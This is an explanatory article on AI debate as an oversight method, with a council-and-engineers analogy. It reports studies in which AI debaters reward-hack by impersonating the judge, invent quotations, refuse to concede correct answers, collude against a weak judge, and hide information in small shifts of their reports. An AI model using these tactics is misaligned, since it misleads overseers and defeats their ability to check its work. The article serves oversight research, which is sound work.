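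Carro and colleagues tested whether AI models do this. They recorded each model's own view on a question, described a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they knew nothing about the judge. They were more persuasive when they defended their original view. However, another AI model that compared individual arguments rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant, so a polished argument is poor evidence that the debater believes it. The questions had no agreed answers and the judge was an AI model, so the study doesn't show that debate tends to favour the truth. It does suggest that the engineers should state their positions in writing before they learn which answer the councillors prefer.

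The order of speaking can also matter. When the debaters took turns, the AI judge in this study favoured whoever spoke second. The human judges of the detective debates seemed to favour whoever spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories kept the same order throughout, so the difference may come from the stories. A judge can avoid the problem by having both sides submit each round of written arguments at the same time.

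The second debater can defend a rival answer or only criticise the first debater's answer. On a yes-or-no question this makes little difference, because showing that "yes" is wrong establishes "no". On an open question, such as what caused a crack, a critic can show that fatigue doesn't fit the evidence without knowing the actual cause. This helps when both of the obvious answers are false. But a critic has no answer of its own for anyone to attack, and if it is rewarded only when the other side loses, it has no reason to admit that a good answer is good.

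### Training a solver and a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test so far of debate as a training method, used a solver and a critic. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics to play both roles. As "Alice", the model solved a problem, and as "Bob", it saw her solution and wrote a critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training, then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. If it sided with Alice six times, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

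The team compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In one she had no critic, and the judge's verdict on her solution was the reward. In the other the reward came from an answer key. At its best, her accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers.

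The gap was less than five points wide, so the gain in accuracy was only about two points. The critic mattered more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked if there is no answer key, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

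Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problems. Later in training he rarely conceded that a solution was right, though he had often done so early on. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe him using bold type and capitals and demanding that the judge reject Alice's solution because of some catastrophic flaw. In early trials with no limit on length, his critiques grew longer, he won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team had to cap his critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, although his private reasoning had no limit. They acknowledge that the cap may have kept him from explaining subtle errors.

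Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who has to argue the case as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. They can accept some lying from him because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answers. A council can't accept that lying, because it needs its verdict from the debate itself.

Instructions had little effect on how either player behaved. In one version, the team told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but he ended up attacking just as he did when told to attack. In another, they told Alice to give wrong answers, but through training on the judge's verdicts she learned to solve the problems anyway. Reputation and conscience may restrain people more than a prompt restrains a model. Still, if a council asks its engineers to be fair but pays only the winner, the pay gives them a reason to be unfair.

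The obvious remedy is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with Bob, using the answer key to reward him for correct verdicts whether he supported Alice or refuted her. He improved only slowly. When his only task was to say whether her solutions were correct, he learned to do so accurately, so his slow progress was not due to a lack of knowledge. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too unpredictably for Bob to learn from it. If so, an honest expert needs to know the answer and also have the separate skill of getting a weaker judge to accept it.

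They also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned nearly to its level with the ordinary judge, even though she too began using capitals and accusations. A reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge. A council that can't check a critique itself therefore has more reason to insist on hearing a reply.

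Even the ordinary judge had advantages that a layperson lacks. It could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, and every problem had a single answer that was right or wrong.

### How much the critic needs to improve

Wells and colleagues trained debaters at about the same time, on an easier set of competition problems. The open model Qwen3-30B was both solver and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, ending between the levels it reached with no critic and with an answer key. But after the first 50 training steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and denounce it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply. These were single training runs. Kenton and colleagues say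 that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. The research group Arcadia Alignment explains that training only needs verdicts to favour correct answers on average. If the judge rejects 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still three times as likely to win as a wrong one. This is little help to someone who needs a single verdict to be correct.

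In the summer of 2026, Arcadia Alignment published a cheaper way to test such set-ups, without any training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver could draw, say, ten solutions and submit the one that did best with the judge. This "best-of-N" selection imitates training because it favours whatever the judge rates highly. They could do the same for the critic, and so strengthen either side separately.

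The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. When the solver picked its solutions without a critic, it won more often on the programming questions but was right less often, another case of judge hacking. On the puzzles, picking this way raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, where it improved the solver's success with the judge more than its accuracy. Choosing the critic's best attacks instead of average ones made no clear difference overall.

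That last result doesn't fit well with the DeepMind study, in which critics that did not train alongside Alice were no better than no critic. The most likely explanation is that picking the best of ten or twenty puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does. An ordinary critic may be good enough until the solver has learned what that critic misses. But the best-of-N study used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

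One of its examples shows how a critic can win with a bad argument for a true conclusion. A walker starts at the middle of a three-point path and moves at random between neighbouring points, and the problem is to find the average number of steps it takes to visit both ends. The solver's program used a formula that gives 6. One critique's calculation for this case also gave 6, which left the judge thinking that the program was more likely right than wrong. Another critique gave 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's confidence in the program fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four more to reach the other, with an even chance of getting there every two steps. The second critique was right that the program was wrong, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was also wrong.

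### Rewarding agreement

Another approach is to stop rewarding debaters for winning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from mediation, where a third party helps opponents settle a dispute instead of deciding it for them. Two expert models look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives an answer.

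The test used 620 cases in which two AI models had given different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question and one was right. The questions came from three collections of expert-level problems, one of them limited to biology, physics and chemistry. The judges were two much weaker AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. They saw the same questions as the experts, so they had less expertise but not less information.

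| How the judge reached an answer | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a standard debate | 49.2% |
| After reading separate arguments from each expert | 57.0% |
| After a joint search for the crux | 62.1% |
| For comparison: always taking the stronger expert's answer | 64.6% |

The joint search did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of experts, judges and question sets. Debate did badly, given that a judge who tossed a coin between the two experts' answers would have been right half the time. Judges also did better reading the experts' separate arguments than watching them argue.

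The judges contributed little to the 62.1%, however. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer, right or wrong, 605 times out of 607. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the two expert models agreed on the right answer. A judge who always believed the stronger expert would have done slightly better, though a novice often doesn't know which expert is stronger. The benefit averaged 21.3 points with one pair of experts and 4.3 with the other. In a further test with the second pair, the weakest judges benefited, while stronger ones did about three points better with debate.

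All of this assumes that the experts are honest. Jiang and colleagues say that debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest expert. This seems to underrate debate, which Irving and colleagues designed to work when one side is lying, as long as the other side wants to expose the lie. In a joint search, a stubborn liar can hold out until an open-minded colleague gives in. A council with two trustworthy engineers could reasonably ask them to look for the crux of their disagreement together, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and to debate only what they can't settle. If the council suspects that either engineer is dishonest, it needs an opponent for that engineer who gains by disagreeing.

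### When the opponents collude

Debate fails if both debaters want the judge to believe the same false answer. In the prime-counting example, Bob exposed Alice's false total of 26 by pointing to the half of the range that contained her error. If he is secretly on her side, he challenges the other half, where her count is correct. They keep dividing that half until they reach a single number, which the judge checks and finds Alice is right about. The judge then accepts 26, despite following the rules correctly.

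The judge relies on the opponent, Bob, to choose what to check, and if Bob is colluding with Alice, he chooses something sound. The judge can't tell whether Bob is withholding an objection or there is none to raise. Bob can even make the debate look fierce by attacking several of Alice's strong points and losing each time, which would leave the judge more confident in her.

Making one side's win the other's loss is supposed to prevent this, but it only covers the rewards the judge hands out. If the winning engineer gets a £5,000 fee, and both engineers' firms expect £50,000 of work from an unnecessary repair, each gains more from the repair than from winning. They can collude without ever meeting, because each can work out that it is better not to mention the strongest argument against the repair. The council's best protection is an opponent who would lose something if the repair went ahead,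 such as an engineer whose own design would become unnecessary.

AI models might collude in the same way, especially if the two debaters are copies of one model with the same aims. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two models already hostile to their supervisors could easily cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore plan to start debate training while the models are still well-behaved enough not to collude, and to rely on competition for reward to keep them from learning to collude. Their experiments did not test whether this works, since Alice and Bob had nothing to gain from each other's success.

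## Narrowing the dispute to one claim the judge can check

Two well-matched engineers who each gain by exposing the other's mistakes can still confuse a council if they may say anything in any order. A team at OpenAI found this in 2019, when it held loosely structured debates on problems from *Thinking Physics*. The honest debaters did not win reliably, and the team spent much of the next year changing the rules to address the causes.

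### Debates without rules

At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Barnes and colleagues planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The team would compare the workers' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one.

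The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. In theory an honest debater has a systematic advantage, and the team wanted it to be large enough for participants to notice. This target was also quick to check, so the team could change a rule and try again.

Dishonest debaters often won by evasion. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question instead. Judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had answered, and in many debates each side ended up repeating its most appealing point.

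Dishonest debaters also won by controlling how the judge thought about the problem. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking this framework did worse than those who had presented their own case.

Barnes asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists discuss something you don't understand at all, each saying the other's argument has a flaw. However closely you listen, you can't tell which alleged flaw to look into. The physicists can, and the team wanted rules that would make use of their knowledge.

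### The physics of the floating ice

The problem of floating ice with an air bubble inside illustrates the rules. In the iceberg version, the tub is full to the brim, so the question is whether water spills over when the ice melts.

Suppose 920 grams of ice surround a bubble of 100 cubic centimetres. The air weighs about a tenth of a gram, so we can ignore it. The iceberg displaces, or pushes aside, its own weight of water. A gram of water fills one cubic centimetre, so the iceberg displaces 920 cubic centimetres. It melts into 920 grams of water, which fill the same 920 cubic centimetres, so the water level stays the same.

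The bubble only makes the iceberg float higher. *Ice Cube Melting in Water* (Blinder, 2013) gives the density of ice as 0.917 grams per cubic centimetre, so 920 grams of it fill about 1,003 cubic centimetres. Without a bubble, 83 of these would be above the surface. The bubble increases the iceberg's volume to 1,103 cubic centimetres, with 183 above the surface.

Many people get this wrong even without a bubble. When students taking the University of Illinois' *Physics 101* had to say whether the water would rise, fall or stay level, no more than 55% chose the same answer, so at most 55% were right. An experiment settles the case without a bubble. When Blinder dropped an ice cube into a beaker of water, the level rose from 175.0 to 194.5 millilitres and stayed there while the ice melted.

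A judge who has learned the answer for an iceberg with a bubble in it can't safely apply it to other icebergs. *Icebergs in Baths*, a discussion on a physics forum, also considers an iceberg with a railroad spike frozen into it. While the ice holds it up, a 79-gram iron spike displaces an extra 79 cubic centimetres of water. Once the spike lies on the bottom of the tub, it displaces only its own volume, about 10 cubic centimetres, so the water level falls.

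Even "stays the same" ignores some small effects. University of Illinois Physics Van's *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007) points out that melting ice cools the water around it, which makes the water shrink slightly, or expand slightly if it is colder than about 4 °C. A dishonest debater could exaggerate the importance of this, so it helps if whoever defines the question rules beforehand that temperature doesn't count.

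### A round of structured debate

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues adopted, each round is about one claim and one objection to it. It has these steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, supporting their position with two to four short claims. The position and the claims together may not exceed 250 characters, or about forty words.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument at the same time, again in no more than 250 characters. They may object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
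3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the whole subject of the next round. This step is recursion.
5. The rounds stop when no challenged objection is left or when the debate reaches a depth limit, a maximum number of rounds fixed in advance.
6. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

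Because the debaters write at the same time, neither benefits from going first or last. Both must present a case, so neither can spend the whole debate criticizing the other's, and the judge always sees more than one way to approach the problem. The length limits keep the reading within ten minutes. To save space, debaters can number a phrase and later refer to it by that number, and the judge can trust that the number stands for exactly those words.

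In the free-form debates, a debater could ignore an awkward objection until everyone had forgotten it. The rule about conceding or challenging makes the debater either accept the objection or risk the whole debate on disputing it. Recursion keeps debaters from returning to a favourite point once the subject has narrowed to something else.

In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater might argue that the water spills over because the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes, which increases its displacement. The honest debater objects that the displacement doesn't increase. If the dishonest debater challenges this, the next round is only about displacement, and the honest debater says that the iceberg displaces 920 cubic centimetres of water both before and after the air escapes. If the opponent disputes that too, another round might be about whether 920 grams of floating ice displace 920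 grams of water. This would be the decisive claim, the last and narrowest one, which determines the verdict. The judge can decide it without thinking about bubbles, melting or full tubs.

A debater can lose the whole debate over one small claim. This harsh rule is useful because any false claim might become the subject of the last round, so making even one is risky. The team made the test hard for the honest debater by letting the dishonest one choose which challenged objection came next, so the honest debater had to be ready to win on every point still in dispute.

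In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. The judge may look back at earlier rounds, but only to understand what the words mean.

Sometimes a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection. The team told judges to assume that a full debate would probably have led them to accept those objections, and that there were no other obvious ones, but was fairly sure this instruction was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, which means many objections will be bad. The honest debater may still concede a bad objection if challenging it looks riskier.

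### Assuming that one side is honest

The judge is told to assume that one debater is completely honest, so the judge can treat any claim that both debaters accept as true. In the iceberg debate, once both sides agree that a floating object displaces its own weight of water, the judge can rely on this without already knowing Archimedes' principle. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses. Looking for a lie can be much easier than weighing two long arguments.

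The assumption will often be false, but Barnes and colleagues argued that this needn't matter when debate is used to train AI models. If the judge prefers an honest debater to a dishonest one more than half the time, whatever the dishonest one tries, then each model does best by being honest. It makes no difference how the judge would decide between two liars. They worried, however, that a model that starts out dishonest might not be rewarded for becoming slightly more honest.

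A council that hears a single debate can't rely on this argument. If both engineers hold the same mistaken belief about the strength of old welds, the assumption leads the council to accept their mistake as fact. The council could reduce this risk by asking another engineer to check the claims that both sides accepted.

### Paying to choose the next claim

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had changed how a debate moves from one round to the next. They didn't want the judge to choose the next claim, because the judge would be guessing. Letting a randomly selected debater choose doesn't work either, since a dishonest debater can bring up the same question every time and keep the debate from reaching anything the judge understands. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about a dishonest debater forcing a draw as about one winning, because debates that always end in draws are useless.

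Their solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate goes next. After each round, both debaters say whether they will accept the deduction. If only one is willing, that debater takes the deduction and chooses. If both are willing, one of them gets the choice at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose a debater gains 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the error is can reach it in five choices, win, and still have 90 points. A dishonest debater who searches through a sound argument finds no error and never earns back the points lost. The penalty has to suit the number of choices the dispute requires, though. Finding a false count among $2^{100}$ numbers takes about a hundred halvings, so a 2-point penalty deducts about 200 points, twice what the debater gains by winning.

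Barnes and Christiano also needed a way to score uncertain claims. Suppose that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply picks whoever was closer to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one side's probabilities over the other's. If the claim is true, the exaggerator gains

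$$\log_2\frac{0.9999}{0.98} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

and if it is false, the exaggerator loses

$$\log_2\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

On average, exaggerating costs about 0.12 bits, so honesty is the better policy.

Another problem arises when the honest debater knows that two of the opponent's claims can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance hides the contradiction. Under the revised rules, the honest debater can give the probability that the second claim is true if the first is, which here is zero.

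### True claims that mislead together

Recursion gives a dishonest debater a new opportunity, because someone who makes only true claims can still suggest a false conclusion. Consider three statements about the iceberg:

- The bubble makes it float higher.
- It sinks lower when water replaces the air.
- Lowering an object into a full tub makes the water spill over.

The statements are all true, but together they wrongly suggest that the tub will overflow. The water level doesn't change, because as the ice sinks, water fills the hole left by the air. An honest debater who has to dispute one of the statements will lose.

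Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding another question to every round: which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in it? The honest debater can choose this question as the next topic and use the new round to explain where the water goes.

The extra question helps only with implications that affect the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied what else a debater can convey while giving a correct answer. In their mathematical model, one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors in each. The debater can shift many reports very slightly to pass on information about an unrelated matter, with hardly any risk of losing, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They proposed having the opponent check several rounds together, since small errors are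 easier to detect when they persist.

Similarly, an engineer before the council could argue truthfully and correctly about the stress in the girder, but pick examples that make the councillors distrust the firm that built it. The opponent has little reason to object if the choice of examples doesn't affect who wins.

### One phrase with two meanings

Narrowing a dispute also makes ambiguous language more dangerous, because the judge sees only a small piece of the argument, without the context that would show what the words meant. This became the main problem for Barnes and colleagues when they introduced recursion. The switch between two meanings of "the iceberg's displacement" is an example.

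Suppose that the whole bubble is below the waterline and that water flows in as the air escapes. The volumes below the waterline, in cubic centimetres, are:

| | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ice | 820 | 920 |
| Air | 100 | 0 |
| Ice and air together | 920 | 920 |

The dishonest debater uses "displacement" to mean the displacement of the ice alone when defending the claim that displacement increases, and the total displacement when defending the claim that an increase makes the water spill over.

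In general, the dishonest debater argues that $X$ is true and implies $Y$, where $X$ has two meanings. One is true but doesn't imply $Y$, and the other implies $Y$ but is false. Barnes and colleagues compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but has only 250 characters and has to refer to a part of the argument the judge is no longer looking at. In practice this didn't work reliably. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity either, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. Even "weight" could mean the pull of gravity on the iceberg or the slightly smaller force with which it presses down, since the surrounding air holds it up a little. Agreeing on definitions only helps with ambiguities that people notice in advance.

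### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes told Filan that she first considered making the debaters list in advance every claim they might need. But a debate can develop in so many ways that nobody could list them all. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

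The team called this cross-examination. Unlike a witness in court, the one who answers hasn't seen how the argument went on. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for their own method, in which the opponent points to one wrong step in a computation.)

With AI models, it is easy to let a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The software saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy a question, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The copy has the debate up to that statement, but no record of which part of the argument the opponent has attacked since. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes very little of the judge's time.

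Before deciding which part of the argument to attack, the honest debater in the iceberg debate asks whether "displacement" meant the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of ice and air together.

If the copies usually answer that they meant the ice alone, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and disputes the next step. The volume of ice below the waterline has increased by 100 cubic centimetres, but the volume of air has decreased by the same amount, so nothing makes the water spill over.

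If the copies usually answer that they meant the ice and air together, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The displacement is 920 cubic centimetres both before and after, because the air escaped instead of sinking lower.

If the copies give both answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. When each copy picks one of the two meanings at random, the chance that all ten agree is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%. This test could also hurt an honest debater who is sometimes careless, because if one answer in ten is wrong, a set of ten answers will contain a contradiction about 65% of the time. The judge should therefore consider whether a contradiction matters to the argument.

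Finally, the copies may refuse to answer or say they meant neither. The honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that doesn't help, quote the refusal to show that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues thought that a debater who won't commit to a claim shouldn't be able to rely on it later. They suspected that if any strategy could defeat cross-examination, it would combine evasion with inconsistency.

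They gave a simpler example with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and says two of the five are "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, once in each half of the range. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime between them.

### Why cross-examination makes debate more powerful in theory

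With perfect players, ordinary debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to the class NEXP. For example, two engineers might disagree about a computer simulation that calculates the stress at a million points in the girder over a billion steps.

Without cross-examination, the two engineers would repeatedly halve the simulation, comparing the girder's state at each midpoint. That state is a million numbers, too many to show the judge, so the dishonest engineer describes it loosely, perhaps as "high stress near the weld". Many states fit this description. Some follow from the beginning of the simulation and others lead to the false result at the end, but none does both. Whichever half the honest engineer attacks, the dishonest one can claim to have meant a state that fits that half.

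With cross-examination, the honest engineer can ask a copy from the start of the debate for a single number, such as the stress at one point after 600 million steps. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer. To avoid contradictions, all the copies have to answer as if reading from one fixed record of the simulation, which would contain $10^{15}$ numbers but which nobody has to write down.

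If the final result is false, at least one number in the record doesn't follow from the numbers before it. The honest engineer narrows the dispute to one such number. If each number depends only on the stress at a few neighbouring points one step earlier, the judge has very little to check.

NEXP contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Such a solution could be like a school timetable with too many entries for anyone to write down, let alone check for clashes. Cross-examination lets the judge check a few entries as if the whole timetable existed. Computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

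The judge may still be unable to verify some of the answers these results cover. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that a method reaches a complexity class if perfect players always give the right answers to problems in that class. If we count only the answers that a limited judge could verify, ordinary debate reaches no further than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

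Perfect players can also find any flaw, however long the argument is, but real players sometimes can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different set of rules meant to overcome this problem.

The theory also assumes that each debater can predict how a copy of the other will answer. A reader of Barnes and colleagues objected that two copies of one model may spend their effort on different things, so neither knows what the other has worked out. Barnes's version of debate avoids this by letting the models share their internal calculations, which two human engineers can't do.

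### Cross-examining people

People can't be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copying in its experiments with human debaters, one of which was backtracking. The debaters tell each other as much as possible beforehand about what they mean. If an answer still surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the point where the unclear term first came up. The debater who used the term commits to a meaning, and the questioner may choose a different line of attack.

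If a debate reaches its end without backtracking, each side could predict the other's answers, which is as good as if both had committed to their answers in advance. But a debater who is about to lose can keep claiming to be surprised. The method therefore depends on good faith, which researchers can expect from colleagues but a council can't expect from rival engineers.

Barnes and colleagues also designed a version with teams of two, in which each debater's partner waits outside the room. If Alice suspects Bob of changing what he meant, she asks a question that Bob and his partner both answer. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement, along with any notes Bob wrote about it. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team, because it suggests that Bob's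 answer depended on what happened after the original statement.

The team had not tried this version when it published the rules, and a reader soon found a weakness. If Bob has been consistent, the two answers look alike, but Alice's partner still guesses correctly half the time. A debater who expects to lose can therefore improve their chances by falsely accusing the other of inconsistency.

In the version that Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, the partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the questions about it. This gives debaters a good reason to leave clear notes, because someone else will have to explain what they meant.

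A council could use this method if each side brought two engineers. Suppose one engineer says the load on the girder exceeded the design limit, and the dispute later depends on whether "the load" included the jolt when a lorry hits a pothole. That engineer's partner, who has been waiting outside, reads the transcript up to that remark and says what it meant. The questions need to be about points that matter to the argument, because two honest engineers might well answer an obscure one differently. Partners could also agree beforehand to be vague, and then the opponent can only quote their vague answers to the judge.

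Barnes and Christiano hired judges for the human experiments through Positly, an online recruitment service, but many of the early ones were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then added a short test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful readers who still found the debate questions hard.

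Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she thought the new rules had fixed several problems, including ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right part of an argument. The evidence came from the team's own practice debates. Cross-examination looked promising in several, but the team gave no success rate to compare with its 90% target.

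## Checking the decisive claim and reaching a verdict

Suppose the two engineers have narrowed their dispute to one step in a calculation. One says that dividing the force on the weld by its area gives 180 newtons per square millimetre, and the other says it gives 90. A councillor can ask which engineer seems more believable, or do the division. Narrowing the dispute is only worth the trouble if the councillor does the division, because the council could have judged who seemed more believable without narrowing the dispute.

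### Verifying a claim or weighing testimony

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how much this choice can matter for AI judges. The experiment used five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. A proposer offered a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, the judge ruled the solution right or wrong. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so its disadvantage was in expertise. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

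The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For each verdict, F1 combines two proportions. For "wrong", these are the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that were correct and the share of wrong solutions that it caught. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

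The researchers also reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
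| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the judge checked less once a critic had given an opinion, and often just summarised the critic. People may do the same when someone else appears to have done the work. But the critics in these pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from listening to them. Five pairings are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

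Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about the same share of correct solutions. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and removing the later speeches left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, a second adviser defending its own solution was no substitute for a critic. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as strong as the debaters, the critic's benefit shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge could assess solutions well without help.

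These critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win, so their results may not mean that a council needs only one good critique. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply mattered when the critic had learned to invent quotations and the judge was too weak to notice.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics, and debate now helped in five of eight pairings. After a reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, Elasky and colleagues also calculated plain accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in those five. In one mathematics pairing where debate helped, the critic seems to have done little more than undo the harm from the proposer's defence. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after hearing the proposer defend it, and 0.746 after a debate.

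Even the judges that appeared to check relied heavily on the critic. In the first pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is because critics made their mistakes on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues thought the judges were probably mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

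Checking can also introduce errors. In some of the programming debates, the proposer and critic were both right, but the judge invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic mistake in it and overruled them. A human judge can guard against this by showing the calculation to both sides before ruling.

### Counting only passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out a stricter procedure, in which what an adviser says counts in favour of a claim only if it passes a check. The procedure has one AI adviser and a human verifier instead of two debaters. The verifier may ask for clarification, but the answers don't count in the claim's favour. The verifier rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

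To decide how many passed checks are enough, the verifier needs an upper limit $q$ on the chance that a false claim passes each check. The verifier starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by $1/q$ after every passed check, and accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, whatever the adviser says.

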